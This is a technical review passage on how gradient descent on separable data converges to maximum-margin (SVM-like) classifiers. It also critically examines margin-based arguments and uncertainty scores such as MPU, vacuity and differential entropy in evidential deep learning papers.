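*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) uses a small dataset that shows the effect. One class contains the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), the other contains their mirror images through the origin, and twelve more points lie further from the boundary. In the two-class form of the problem, which needs only one weight vector, the maximum-margin solution is (0.5, 0.5). This vector is the sum of the four nearest points, each multiplied by 1/8, with a minus sign for the second class (own calculation). The other twelve points contribute nothing to the sum, so deleting them would not move the boundary.

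Often only a small share of the examples are support vectors, but this is not guaranteed. Soudry and colleagues show that almost every separable two-class dataset has no more support vectors than input dimensions. Their own example has four in two dimensions, an exception caused by its symmetry. With 50,000 examples and 512 features, the limit is about 1% of the examples. If the features outnumber the examples, the limit allows every example to be a support vector. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) gives a condition under which every example can lie exactly on the margin, so that all of them may be support vectors.

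An SVM differs from an ordinary classifier in that some training examples get a coefficient of exactly zero. At the optimum of cross-entropy plus (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights, a linear softmax classifier's weights are also a weighted sum of training inputs, with coefficients (t_ik − p_ik)/λ (own calculation), where t_ik is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, and p_ik is the predicted probability. Since softmax probabilities never reach 0 or 1, every example keeps some influence. An SVM loss can produce exact zeros because, as Doğan and colleagues note, it is zero over a whole region of outputs.

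A large worst-case margin is also not always the right aim. If three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at some input, the expected Crammer–Singer loss is lowest when all three logits are equal, so minimising it does not favour the most likely class. Raising that class's logit by a small amount t increases the loss from 1 to 1 + 0.2t (own calculation). Doğan and colleagues prove that no setting of C fixes this, and they recommend the Weston–Watkins machine instead, based on their experiments.

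### How cross-entropy training finds the same classifier

On separable data, infinitely many linear classifiers get every training example right. Since cross-entropy has no finite optimum there, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. Soudry and colleagues asked in which direction they grow. For two classes, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the SVM solution and the remainder ρ(t) grows far more slowly than log t. Dividing by the norm leaves a direction that converges to that of ŵ. The loss contains no term for the margin, so researchers call this tendency an implicit bias of the training procedure.

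The mechanism is easiest to see with the loss exp(−z), where z is an example's margin, because each example then contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−z). If two examples have normalised margins of 1 and 2, the first contributes 2.7 times as much as the second when the norm of the weights is 1, and about 22,000 times as much when the norm is 10 (own calculation). As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all of the gradient. The weights are the sum of these gradients over training, so in the limit they are a weighted sum of the nearest examples, which is the condition that defines the SVM solution. Cross-entropy behaves the same way because it is close to exp(−z) for large margins.

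Soudry and colleagues prove the corresponding result for cross-entropy with K classes, where the limit solves the separable Crammer–Singer problem given above. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data* (Ravi, Scott and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to other PERM losses that decay exponentially. Ordinary training therefore maximises the worst-case margin by default, at least in the limit and for linear classifiers.

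The result requires separable data, which excludes inputs with mixed labels, such as the earlier 60/40 example. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) shows that for two-class datasets that are only partly separable, the weights converge to a finite point in the directions that the inseparable examples occupy. They grow without limit only at right angles to those directions.

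Whether training approaches the SVM solution also depends on the optimiser. Adding momentum made no difference in Soudry and colleagues' experiments, but Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, reached zero training error without approaching that solution. Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, show that Adam converges to the classifier with the largest margin relative to its largest single weight, not relative to the norm. A fixed amount of weight decay also changes the limit because it keeps the weights finite, and the classifier approaches the SVM solution only as the decay shrinks towards zero.

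### How long it takes

The gap between the current direction and the SVM direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t. Halving the gap therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million, for example, halves the gap but cuts the loss about a thousandfold (own calculation). *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) shows that for linear models with the exponential loss, much larger steps late in training improve the rate to log(t)/√t.

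Soudry and colleagues looked for signs of the same process in a convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without regularisation.

| Epoch | Norm of the weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

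The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. Growing weights increase the magnitude of every margin, including the negative margins of misclassified images, so the network becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes. The pattern fits the theory, but the table does not include margins, and the error fell by only 0.2 points over the last 3,600 epochs. A network that stops training after a few hundred epochs may still be far from any maximum-margin solution.

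### Why the tail of the loss matters

The tail of a loss is the way it approaches zero as the margin grows. If the loss decays exponentially, the gradient concentrates on the examples nearest the decision boundary as the weights grow. A loss such as 1/z, where z is the margin, does not have this effect, because doubling the weights halves the loss on every example and leaves their relative influence unchanged.

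A constructed two-class problem shows the consequence. If we reverse the sign of every input from the second class, a weight vector w classifies an example correctly when w · x is positive. One example is then at (1, 0) and a thousand are at (0, 1). The largest possible normalised margin is 0.71, reached when w points halfway between the two positions. For each size of the weights, the table gives the smallest normalised margin of the classifier with the lowest loss (own calculations).

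| Norm of the weights | Loss exp(−z) | Loss 1/z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Under the exponential loss, the effect of having a thousand examples against one fades as the weights grow. Under the 1/z loss that effect remains, and the boundary stays close to the single example.

Ji and colleagues prove that if the lowest-loss classifiers of increasing size converge to a direction, gradient descent converges to the same one. For two classes, they show that exponential tails always lead to the maximum margin. Polynomial tails, such as 1/z or 1/z², also lead to a direction, but its margin can be poor. In their worst case for 1/z, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, while the best possible margin stays constant. They also construct a loss that alternates between exp(−z) and 1/z infinitely often, under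 which the lowest-loss classifier never settles on a direction. Nacson and colleagues find that the maximum-margin result holds for a large family of tails that fall faster than any polynomial, and fails for heavier tails.

A loss with a polynomial tail does not necessarily produce a bad classifier. In Ji and colleagues' setting, every limiting direction still classifies all the training examples correctly, and they say that the poorer margin does not fully explain why practitioners avoid such losses. But a loss does not necessarily maximise the margin just because it decreases as the margin grows.

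### Deep networks

The theorems above concern linear classifiers, but they also apply to the last layer of a deep network if the features it receives stop changing and are separable. Lyu and Li analyse all the layers together, for networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units qualify if they have no bias terms. They show that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases under gradient descent with very small steps.

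The guarantee for deep networks is weaker than in the linear case. Any direction that the weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of the margin problem. The best solution must satisfy these conditions, but other solutions may too, so a deep network can settle on a margin smaller than the largest available.

In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST, the normalised margin kept growing after the network had fitted the data, but very slowly at a constant learning rate. It grew much faster when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. This schedule took the training loss below 10^−800, far smaller than any positive number that standard floating-point arithmetic can represent. Longer training also noticeably increased the distance from both training and test images to the decision boundary.

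## The argument that evidential training approaches a support vector machine

On separable data, ordinary cross-entropy training already approaches the Crammer–Singer SVM. *Stop Guessing* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly claims that, in evidential training, minimising expected cross-entropy "implicitly encourages solutions akin to multi-class Support Vector Machines". The paper uses this claim to justify MPU, a new uncertainty score based on margins.

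Li and colleagues' argument combines a lower bound on the loss, a similarity between the loss gradient and the SVM solution, and a comparison of decision boundaries on toy data. The formulas discussed here come from a third-party summary, Papernotes' *Stop Guessing* (2026), which treats the evidential and SVM objectives as equivalent. In their slides, Li and colleagues more cautiously call the similarity an "analogy".

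### The bound and its proof

Let L be the expected cross-entropy for one example and M its summed margin. The bound is

L ≥ log(1 + (K − 1) min(1, exp(−M))).

With exponential evidence, a short proof uses convexity twice (own derivation). By Jensen's inequality, as noted earlier, expected cross-entropy is never lower than ordinary cross-entropy at the Dirichlet mean:

L ≥ log(S/α_y) = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} α_j/α_y).

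The right-hand side is the plug-in loss that Hayta and colleagues use. Now let z̄ be the average logit of the wrong classes, which equals z_y − M/(K − 1). Since the exponential function is convex, the parameters of the wrong classes add up to at least (K − 1)(exp(z̄) + 1), and therefore

Σ_{j≠y} α_j/α_y ≥ (K − 1)(exp(z̄) + 1)/(exp(z_y) + 1).

If M is zero or negative, z̄ is at least z_y, so the fraction (exp(z̄) + 1)/(exp(z_y) + 1) is at least 1. If M is positive, the fraction is at least exp(z̄ − z_y), because adding 1 to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 makes it larger. Since z̄ − z_y = −M/(K − 1), the result is

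L ≥ log(1 + (K − 1) min(1, exp(−M/(K − 1)))).

This is stronger than the published bound, because M/(K − 1) is no larger than M when M is positive. The difference is large with many classes. With 100 classes and a true class that leads every other by 1, M is 99. Under the published bound, the loss is then at least about 10^−41, and under the stronger one it is at least 3.62 (own calculation).

### What follows from the bound

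A low loss does require a large summed margin, M. With ten classes, a loss of 0.1 is possible only if M is at least 40, which means the correct class leads the wrong classes by an average of at least 4.4 (own calculation).

Papernotes also concludes the converse, that minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising M. This does not follow, because a lower bound does not limit how large the loss can be. In the earlier example of a wrong prediction, with logits (5, 6, −20) and a summed margin of 24, the published bound is below 10^−10, but the actual loss with exponential evidence is about 1.31 (own calculation).

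Maximising the summed margin would produce a different classifier. For a linear classifier with weights of fixed size and equally large classes, the average M over the training set is highest when each weight vector w_k points from the mean of all inputs to the mean of class k (own derivation). Every training example then counts equally, however far it lies from the boundary, so the classifier has no support vectors.

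Maximising the average summed margin can give a very different boundary from an SVM's, as a symmetric version of the dataset used earlier to compare tails shows. Class 1 has one example at (1, 0) and a thousand at (0, 1), and class 2 has their mirror images through the origin. The SVM boundary through the origin is 0.71 away from every example, while the boundary with the largest average summed margin passes within 0.001 of the two isolated examples (own calculation). Maximising the smallest summed margin would be closer to an SVM. With three or more classes, however, this corresponds to the multi-class maximum margin regression that Doğan and colleagues describe, not the Crammer–Singer SVM.

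The bound also has no term for the size of the weights, and "maximum margin" has no meaning without one. If a linear classifier gives every training example a positive logit for its true class and lower logits for the others, multiplying its weights by an ever larger factor drives M to infinity and, with exponential evidence, the loss to zero. This happens whether the boundary lies midway between two classes or almost touches one of them.

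Ordinary cross-entropy, which involves no Dirichlet, satisfies the same bound. It equals log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j − z_y)), so the second convexity step alone is enough to derive the bound. Expected cross-entropy with ReLU or softplus evidence also satisfies it, because both functions are convex and log(e_k + 1) never rises faster than z_k (own derivation). But ReLU evidence does not in general lead to a maximum-margin classifier, because of how fast its loss approaches zero. The bound alone therefore does not prove that training maximises the margin.

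### Belief masses in the place of the SVM's coefficients

For the second part of the argument, Papernotes writes the Crammer–Singer solution as

w_k = (1/β) Σ_i (t_ik − η_ik) x_i,

where β is the strength of the regularisation and t_ik is 1 if k is the true class of example i and 0 otherwise. The coefficients η_ik are non-negative and, for each example, add up to 1 over the classes. The corresponding expression for expected cross-entropy is the direction in which gradient descent moves the weights of the last layer:

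Σ_i (t_ik − b_ik) Ψ(x_i).

Here Ψ(x_i) is the vector of features that the network computes for example i, and b_ik is its belief mass for class k. Papernotes presents this expression as the gradient, but the gradient has the opposite sign. The expression is an approximation that assumes exponential evidence and a large α_y. It follows from the exact gradients given earlier if we replace ψ′(t) with 1/t and treat e_y/α_y as 1.

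Ordinary cross-entropy has the same form, with the softmax probability p_ik in place of the belief mass. With exponential evidence, the two are related by b_k = p_k(1 − u), where u is the vacuity (own derivation). The softmax probabilities match the SVM's coefficients η_ik more closely than the belief masses do, because both the probabilities and the coefficients add up to 1 for each example, whereas the belief masses add up to 1 − u.

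The approximation is good for some examples and poor for others. The table shows how strongly one training example pushes up the logit of its true class, for two classes and exponential evidence (own calculations). The softmax column uses the same logits.

| Evidence for the true class | Evidence for the wrong class | Exact | With belief mass, 1 − b_y | Softmax, 1 − p_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
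| 10 | 90 | 0.853 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.142 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

In the last row, the network is confidently wrong and the true class has almost no evidence. An SVM that allows for errors would treat this example as a support vector, and the formula with belief masses also assigns it nearly the maximum push. The exact push is only a seventh of the formula's value because, with exponential evidence, the gradient contains the factor e_y, which is small here. The first row meets the condition that α_y is large, but the formula still overstates the push by half because it drops the term 1/α_y, which is about half as large as the exact push.

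The similarity to a support vector machine also depends on using the exponential function to compute evidence. With ReLU evidence, the loss has the same gradient, ψ′(S), with respect to every positive wrong-class logit, whatever the class's belief mass.

The comparison is also inexact because the SVM formula gives the weights at the optimum, while the other formula gives one step of training. Weights after many steps contain the sum of all those steps, and the belief masses change during training. The comparison is more exact if training includes weight decay and reaches an optimum, because the weights are then proportional to the final sum over the examples. Ordinary cross-entropy has an optimum of the same form.

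Even then, the coefficients lack the defining property of an SVM. In an SVM, if an example's true class leads by more than the required margin, η_ik equals t_ik exactly and the example has no influence. In evidential training, every example keeps some influence because the belief mass of the true class never reaches 1: 1 − b_y is at least the vacuity K/S, which is always positive. Zhu and Hastie note that kernel logistic regression, a two-class model trained with cross-entropy, lacks the "support points property" for the same reason.

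Papernotes calls uncertain or conflicting examples "dynamic support vectors". The phrase fits loosely, since a larger 1 − b_y means a stronger push, but it applies equally to ordinary training. Uneven pushes lead to an SVM when, as the weights grow, the examples nearest the decision boundary come to outweigh all the others. Whether that happens depends on the loss late in training.

### The limit with exponential evidence

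Suppose that training has gone far enough for the true class to have a lot of evidence and a clear lead. With exponential evidence, the expected cross-entropy ψ(S) − ψ(α_y) is then close to (S − α_y)/α_y. Writing this out in logits gives (own derivation)

L ≈ (K − 1) exp(−z_y) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j − z_y).

For three classes with logits (6, 0, 0) and class 1 true, this gives 0.00992, while the exact loss is 0.00985. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.00495 (own calculations).

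The sum over wrong classes is the form that ordinary cross-entropy takes late in training. The term before it comes from the 1 in α_k = e_k + 1 and acts like K − 1 extra wrong classes whose logits are fixed at zero. The true class's logit must therefore be high in absolute terms as well as relative to the other logits. An SVM has no such requirement, because it depends only on differences between logits. The extra term also puts the loss outside the family of relative-margin losses that Wang and Scott describe.

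Both kinds of term decay exponentially, which makes a maximum-margin limit possible. If we write a linear classifier's weights as B times weights of norm 1, each term in the loss is a constant times exp(−Bm), where m is either the true class's logit or its lead over one rival, both computed with the norm-1 weights. As B grows, the terms with the smallest m dominate the total over the training set, so the lowest-loss classifier of norm B approaches the one that makes the smallest m as large as possible. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003) proved a general condition for such limits, which covers ordinary logistic regression with vanishing regularisation.

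For expected cross-entropy with exponential evidence, the limit solves this problem (own derivation):

minimise ‖w_1‖² + … + ‖w_K‖²

subject to w_{y_i} · x_i − w_k · x_i ≥ 1 and w_{y_i} · x_i ≥ 1 for every example i and every wrong class k.

This is the separable Crammer–Singer problem with an extra constraint on the absolute score. The derivation covers the best classifier at each size of the weights and does not prove that gradient descent follows the same path. Replacing the 1 in α_k = e_k + 1 with a smaller positive constant, as R-EDL does, delays the effect of the extra constraint but does not change the limit. Without any constant, the limit would be the Crammer–Singer SVM.

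The added demand can move the boundary. For example, if class 1 is the point (1, 0) and class 2 is the point (−1, −1), the SVM boundary through the origin is the vertical axis, which is 1 away from both points. In the evidential limit, the weight vectors are (1, 0) and (−0.5, −0.5). These tilt the boundary by 18 degrees and reduce its distance from the first point to 0.95 (own calculation).

The effect shrinks as the number of classes K grows. The weight vectors of the Crammer–Singer SVM sum to zero, so the logits of every input do too. K times the true class's logit therefore equals the sum of its margins over the other K − 1 classes. Each margin is at least 1, so the true class's logit is at least (K − 1)/K, which is only slightly below the required 1 when K is large. Scaling up the SVM's weights by K/(K − 1) satisfies this added requirement. The normalised worst-case margin of the evidential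 limit is therefore at least (K − 1)/K of the largest possible one, or 50% with two classes, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred (own derivation).

A result close to what Li and colleagues claim holds for exponential evidence, separable data and no penalty. It comes from the exponential tail of the loss. Ordinary cross-entropy satisfies the claim better, because its limit is exactly the Crammer–Singer SVM.

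According to Papernotes, Li and colleagues trained a linear evidential classifier with expected cross-entropy on toy datasets. Its boundaries almost coincided with those of a Crammer–Singer SVM and differed from those of a one-versus-rest SVM, which trains a separate two-class machine for each class against all the others. A softmax classifier trained long enough on the same points should also come close to the Crammer–Singer boundaries. Without a softmax classifier as a control, the comparison cannot show that the margin comes from the Dirichlet.

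### ReLU and softplus evidence

ReLU and softplus evidence grow only in proportion to the logit. If the logits of the wrong classes are well below zero and z_y is large, α_y is about z_y and the wrong classes' parameters are about 1 each, so

L ≈ (K − 1)/z_y

With ten classes, a loss of 0.01 requires a logit of about 900 for the true class if evidence grows linearly with the logit, but only 6.8 if it grows exponentially (own calculations).

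This is a polynomial tail, like that of the 1/z loss, so the nearest examples never come to dominate the loss. In the dataset with two isolated examples, symmetry makes the wrong logit the negative of the true one, and with ReLU evidence the loss is exactly 1/(1 + z_y). The lowest-loss boundary therefore ends up only 0.10 from the isolated examples, as it does with the 1/z loss. With exponential evidence, the distance approaches 0.71 (own calculations).

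Growing logits therefore don't imply a maximum margin. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* proves that on linearly separable data, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit for losses with polynomial tails as well as exponential ones.

ReLU also leaves the worst-case margin partly undetermined. Once a wrong class's logit falls below zero, its evidence is zero, and lowering the logit further does not change the loss. With softplus, lowering the logit still reduces the loss, but by an exponentially shrinking amount. In both cases, most of the remaining loss depends on the absolute score of the true class, which an SVM does not use.

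### Mixed labels, penalties and weight decay

The limits above hold only for separable data. On the earlier 60/40 input, minimising expected cross-entropy with exponential evidence keeps raising both logits while their difference stays near 0.41, so the logits' growth there is unrelated to margins.

Penalties on evidence also change the limit. With exponential evidence, the 2018 penalty, which covers only the wrong classes, is roughly proportional to the sum of the e_j², or exp(2z_j), when evidence is small. Adding these terms to the late form of the loss gives two constraints: w_k · x must be at least 1 for examples of class k and at most −1/2 for all other examples (own derivation). Together they give the correct class a lead of at least 1.5 over every other class, which makes the Crammer–Singer constraints redundant. Each remaining constraint involves only one weight vector. If every class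 is linearly separable from the rest, the problem therefore splits into K separate ones, and the limit is a form of one-versus-rest SVM with unequal margins. The toy boundaries differed from those of this kind of SVM.

Penalising the whole Dirichlet gives the true class a finite target of 1/λ units of evidence. With λ = 0.01 and exponential evidence, the target logit is log 100, or about 4.6. If the true class has a logit of 6, training lowers it. An SVM would not, because its loss requires only a minimum lead over the other classes. The penalty thus makes training resemble regression towards a fixed score, in which examples far from the boundary affect the fit as well as those near it.

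Weight decay sets no such target, but with exponential evidence the classifier approaches its maximum-margin limit only as the decay shrinks towards zero, as it does in ordinary training. The effects of the two penalties limit how far the SVM interpretation extends to evidential methods in common use. They do not count against the benchmark experiments that Papernotes reports, because Li and colleagues trained those models without any regularisation of the Dirichlet.

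### A second comparison of margins

Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Evidential Transformation Network* that evidential training enlarges margins. Their method, ETN, converts a trained classifier into an evidential one. A small additional network multiplies the logits by an input-dependent factor, and softplus turns the result into evidence. They offer the argument about margins to justify preferring factors greater than 1.

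Chun and colleagues use the worst-case margin, which avoids the problems of the summed margin. Their loss is the divergence between the network's Dirichlet and a target Dirichlet, rather than plain expected cross-entropy. The target has parameter ν = 10,000 for the true class and 1 for every other class, which corresponds to λ = 1/(ν − 1), or about 0.0001, in the penalty on the whole Dirichlet.

Their theorem assumes that the evidential network has almost reached the target. The true class's parameter is at least ν − η, and each wrong class's parameter exceeds its prior value by at most η. If f is the evidence function and b_y the true class's prior parameter, it follows that the evidential margin is at least

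f⁻¹(ν − b_y − η) − f⁻¹(η).

By the theorem, the evidential network's margin is at least as large as that of an ordinary network with the same loss L on the same example, provided that L is at least log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−G)), where G is the expression above.

With softplus, η = 1 and b_y = 1, G is about 9,997. For ten classes, an ordinary network could have a larger margin only if its loss were below about 10^−4341 (own calculation). The condition on L therefore holds for any loss seen in practice, but only because the assumption already gives the true class a logit of nearly 10,000, a value set by the designer's choice of ν.

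The proof in the supplement does not use the requirement of equal loss either. It uses L only as the cross-entropy of the ordinary network and derives the evidential margin from the assumed closeness to the target. Equal values of the two losses would mean little anyway, because the evidential loss reaches zero at a Dirichlet with finite parameters, whereas ordinary cross-entropy approaches zero only as the margin grows without limit.

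The choice of evidence function matters more than the Dirichlet. With exponential evidence and the same ν, η and b_y, G is log 9,998, or 9.2, and the theorem applies only if L is at least 0.0009 (own calculation). An ordinary network can reach a lower loss, as Soudry and colleagues' network did on CIFAR-10, where its average training loss was 0.00003 after 4,000 epochs. Chun and colleagues chose softplus because the exponential of a large logit can overflow.

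In the supplement to *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun and colleagues compare two VGG16 image networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, one with the evidential loss and softplus evidence and one with ordinary cross-entropy. Histograms show larger margins on the training images for the evidential network. These margins are raw differences between logits, not divided by the size of the weights or features.

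The scale of the loss would lead one to expect such a result. The supplement gives λ = 0.01 for the evidential network and lists ν = 10,000 only for ETN. If λ is the weight of the penalty on the whole Dirichlet, the target logit is about 100, and with ν = 10,000 it would be about 10,000. By contrast, an ordinary network with ten classes and a loss of 0.002 on an example has a margin of between 6.2 and 8.4 on that example (own calculations). A network trained with softplus evidence has to produce much larger logits to minimise its loss, wherever its decision boundaries lie. Testing for a wider separation between classes would require comparing normalised margins or measuring how far images can change before the prediction changes.

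We can infer little about the decision boundary from a raw margin, as ETN shows. In its default form, ETN multiplies all of an input's logits by a single positive factor. The margins grow with the factor, but the logits keep their order, so the prediction stays the same and no decision boundary moves. The Dirichlet does change, because softplus turns the larger logits into more evidence.

Chun and colleagues varied the factor that the method favours in advance and found that larger values improved uncertainty estimates on CIFAR-10 and on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. On RACE, a very large value made the estimates worse. Their theorem does not explain this decline. They suggest that a language model's roughly 100,000 possible outputs make the theorem's condition harder to meet, but they had restricted the model to four answer letters. Even with 100,000 classes, the threshold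 on the loss would rise only from about 10^−4341 to 10^−4337 (own calculation).

Their explanation of why a single factor is enough is more plausible. Following Shen and colleagues, they say that common evidential losses mainly control the Dirichlet's concentration, which one can adjust by rescaling the logits. In the supplement, they add that ETN's benefits are largely empirical, and that such a simple rescaling may work because of limitations in how evidential networks learn.

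## Uncertainty scores and the requirement that they fall with the loss

To flag an unfamiliar input or withhold a doubtful prediction, a program needs one number per input, but a Dirichlet over K classes has K parameters. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and two scores computed from the same model output can disagree about which of two inputs is more certain. Li and colleagues use the margin argument to motivate the requirement that an uncertainty score be lower for inputs with lower training loss. They call this the optimisation-consistency principle and use it to choose between scores. On this basis they reject vacuity, accept differential entropy and introduce a new score, margin-aware predictive uncertainty (MPU).

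### Seven scores from one Dirichlet

As before, m_k is the mean probability of class k, S is the Dirichlet strength and ŷ is the predicted class.

- The largest mean probability is m_ŷ, or α_ŷ/S.
- Vacuity is K/S.
- Expected entropy is the average entropy of the probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet, ψ(S + 1) − Σ_k m_k ψ(α_k + 1).
- Mutual information is the entropy of the mean vector minus the expected entropy.
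- Differential entropy is log B(α) + (S − K)ψ(S) − Σ_k (α_k − 1)ψ(α_k), where B(α) is the constant that normalises the density.
- Dissonance measures conflict between belief masses. The balance of two masses is 1 − |b_j − b_k|/(b_j + b_k), which is 1 if they are equal and 0 if one of them is zero. For each class, one averages its balance with the other classes, weighted by their belief masses, and multiplies the result by the class's own mass. Dissonance is the sum over all classes.
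- MPU is (K − 1)α_ŷ − Σ_{j≠ŷ} α_j.

The largest mean probability and MPU are high when a prediction is certain, and the other five scores are high when it is uncertain. The table gives all seven scores for four Dirichlet distributions, and its last row gives the expected cross-entropy if class 1 is the true class (own calculations).

| Score | (1, 1, 1) | (10, 1, 1) | (10, 10, 1) | (100, 40, 1) |
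|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest mean probability | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Vacuity | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Expected entropy | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Mutual information | 0.265 | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Differential entropy | −0.69 | −2.98 | −2.89 | −5.81 |
| Dissonance | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| MPU | 0 | 18 | 9 | 159 |
| Loss if class 1 is true | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

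The scores disagree mainly because they depend on the mean and the strength to different degrees. Doubling every parameter leaves the largest mean probability unchanged, halves vacuity and doubles MPU. If all the parameters are large, doubling them also roughly halves mutual information and lowers differential entropy by about (K − 1)/2 × log 2 (own derivation).

Dissonance is zero both for (1, 1, 1), which contains no evidence, and for (10, 1, 1), where all the evidence supports one class, so it cannot measure total uncertainty. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2021) pairs it with vacuity, associating high vacuity with unfamiliar inputs and high dissonance with familiar inputs near a class boundary. *Hyper Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Composite Classification Uncertainty* (2024) adds another score, vagueness, for networks trained on labels that name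 a set of classes rather than one.

Vacuity is still used as the epistemic score. In *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, the evidential classifier uses the entropy of the mean as total uncertainty and vacuity as the epistemic part.

### How MPU combines mean and strength

Since the parameters of the other classes add up to S − α_ŷ, the formula for MPU simplifies to

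MPU = Kα_ŷ − S = S(Km_ŷ − 1).

MPU is therefore the strength multiplied by a factor that depends only on the largest mean probability. The factor is 0 when all classes have the same mean probability and approaches K − 1 as the largest mean probability approaches 1.

As a result, MPU cannot distinguish the two cases that the Dirichlet was meant to separate. It is 0 both for (1, 1, 1), where the network has no evidence, and for (100, 100, 100), where it has plenty of evidence that the classes are equally likely. Vacuity is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Li and colleagues present MPU as sensitive both to a lack of evidence and to conflict between classes. That suits a program that should withhold a prediction for either reason, but you cannot tell from a low MPU which reason applies.

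With ReLU evidence and no negative logits, MPU equals the summed margin of the predicted class, so it measures the margin that training supposedly maximises, as its name suggests. With exponential evidence, MPU does not equal the summed margin and depends heavily on the overall height of the logits, which has no effect on any margin. For example, the logits (2, 1, 1) and (5, 4, 4) both have a summed margin of 2, but their MPUs are 9.3 and 188, because adding 3 to every logit multiplies all the evidence by about 20 (own calculations).

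### The rule and the case against vacuity

Papernotes states the rule for pairs of training examples. Let L be the expected cross-entropy of an example with input x and label y, and let u be an uncertainty score. The score is valid if, for any two training examples,

L(x, y) ≤ L(x′, y′) implies u(x) ≤ u(x′).

For MPU, which measures certainty, the second inequality is reversed.

Vacuity violates the rule because it can be higher for an example with a lower loss. Suppose the network outputs (10, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 1) for two examples of class 1. The first has the lower loss, 0.19 against 0.77, because the second splits its evidence equally between class 1 and a wrong class. But the second has more evidence in total, so its vacuity is lower, 0.14 against 0.25.

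The example shows a weakness of vacuity as a guide to errors, since a prediction made from a tie between two classes is wrong about half the time, however much evidence supports each class. Whether this is a defect depends on what the score is for. Vacuity is meant to measure lack of evidence, and (10, 10, 1) does represent more evidence than (10, 1, 1). A user who wants to know whether more data would help should not want the score to rise because two classes overlap.

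Mutual information fails on the same pair, since it is 0.070 for (10, 1, 1) and 0.043 for (10, 10, 1). It ranks the table's four Dirichlets in the same order as vacuity does.

### Applying the rule to the favoured scores

According to Papernotes, differential entropy satisfies the rule, and MPU follows from it. But both scores violate the pairwise rule on another pair in the table. With class 1 true, (100, 40, 1) has a higher loss than (10, 1, 1), 0.35 against 0.19, but both scores rate it as more certain. Its differential entropy is −5.81 against −2.98, and its MPU is 159 against 18. In both scores, its twelvefold greater strength outweighs its less decisive mean.

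Differential entropy also fails when only the evidence for one wrong class changes, as in the example against vacuity. Raising the second parameter from 5 to 9, so that (10, 5, 1) becomes (10, 9, 1), raises the loss from 0.49 to 0.72 but lowers differential entropy from −2.58 to −2.83 (own calculations).

MPU does better here. If two examples are both classified correctly, and the first has at least as much evidence for the true class as the second and no more for any wrong class, then the first has a loss no higher and an MPU no lower (own derivation). Li and colleagues' proposition about MPU is therefore true if it is limited to such pairs. The counterexamples refute the general rule as Papernotes words it, but the original propositions may carry conditions that the summary omits.

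Wrong predictions cause a deeper problem, because a score depends only on the Dirichlet, while the loss also depends on the label. The output (1, 10, 1) has a loss of 0.19 if class 2 is true and 3.02 if class 1 is true. The flat Dirichlet has a loss of 1.50 whatever the label. The rule therefore requires (1, 10, 1) to score no higher than the flat Dirichlet if class 2 is true and no lower if class 1 is true, so the two must have the same score. The same argument works with any other output in place of the flat Dirichlet if the confident output is confident enough, so a score that obeys the rule for every possible output and label must be constant (own derivation).

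A network that has fitted all its training labels has no confidently wrong training examples, so the rule could still hold on its training set. It may fail on test images, where the network can be confidently wrong. Papernotes acknowledges the related limitation that MPU, which uses the predicted class as its reference, may mislead when the prediction is badly wrong.

### The score that the rule selects

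If we apply the rule only to correct predictions, it leaves almost no choice of score. Two outputs with equal loss must have equal scores, because the rule then applies in both directions. The score must therefore be a function of the loss that never decreases as the loss rises. For a correct prediction the loss is

ψ(S) − ψ(α_ŷ),

which one can compute without knowing the label. Any score that obeys the rule for all correct predictions is a non-decreasing function of this quantity (own derivation).

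When evidence is plentiful, ψ(S) − ψ(α_ŷ) is close to −log m_ŷ, the negative logarithm of the largest mean probability. The rule thus leads to a score very close to the highest class probability, which researchers had already used as a baseline in 2016. In the table, only the largest mean probability and expected entropy rank all four Dirichlets in order of loss, and neither rewards strength as MPU does.

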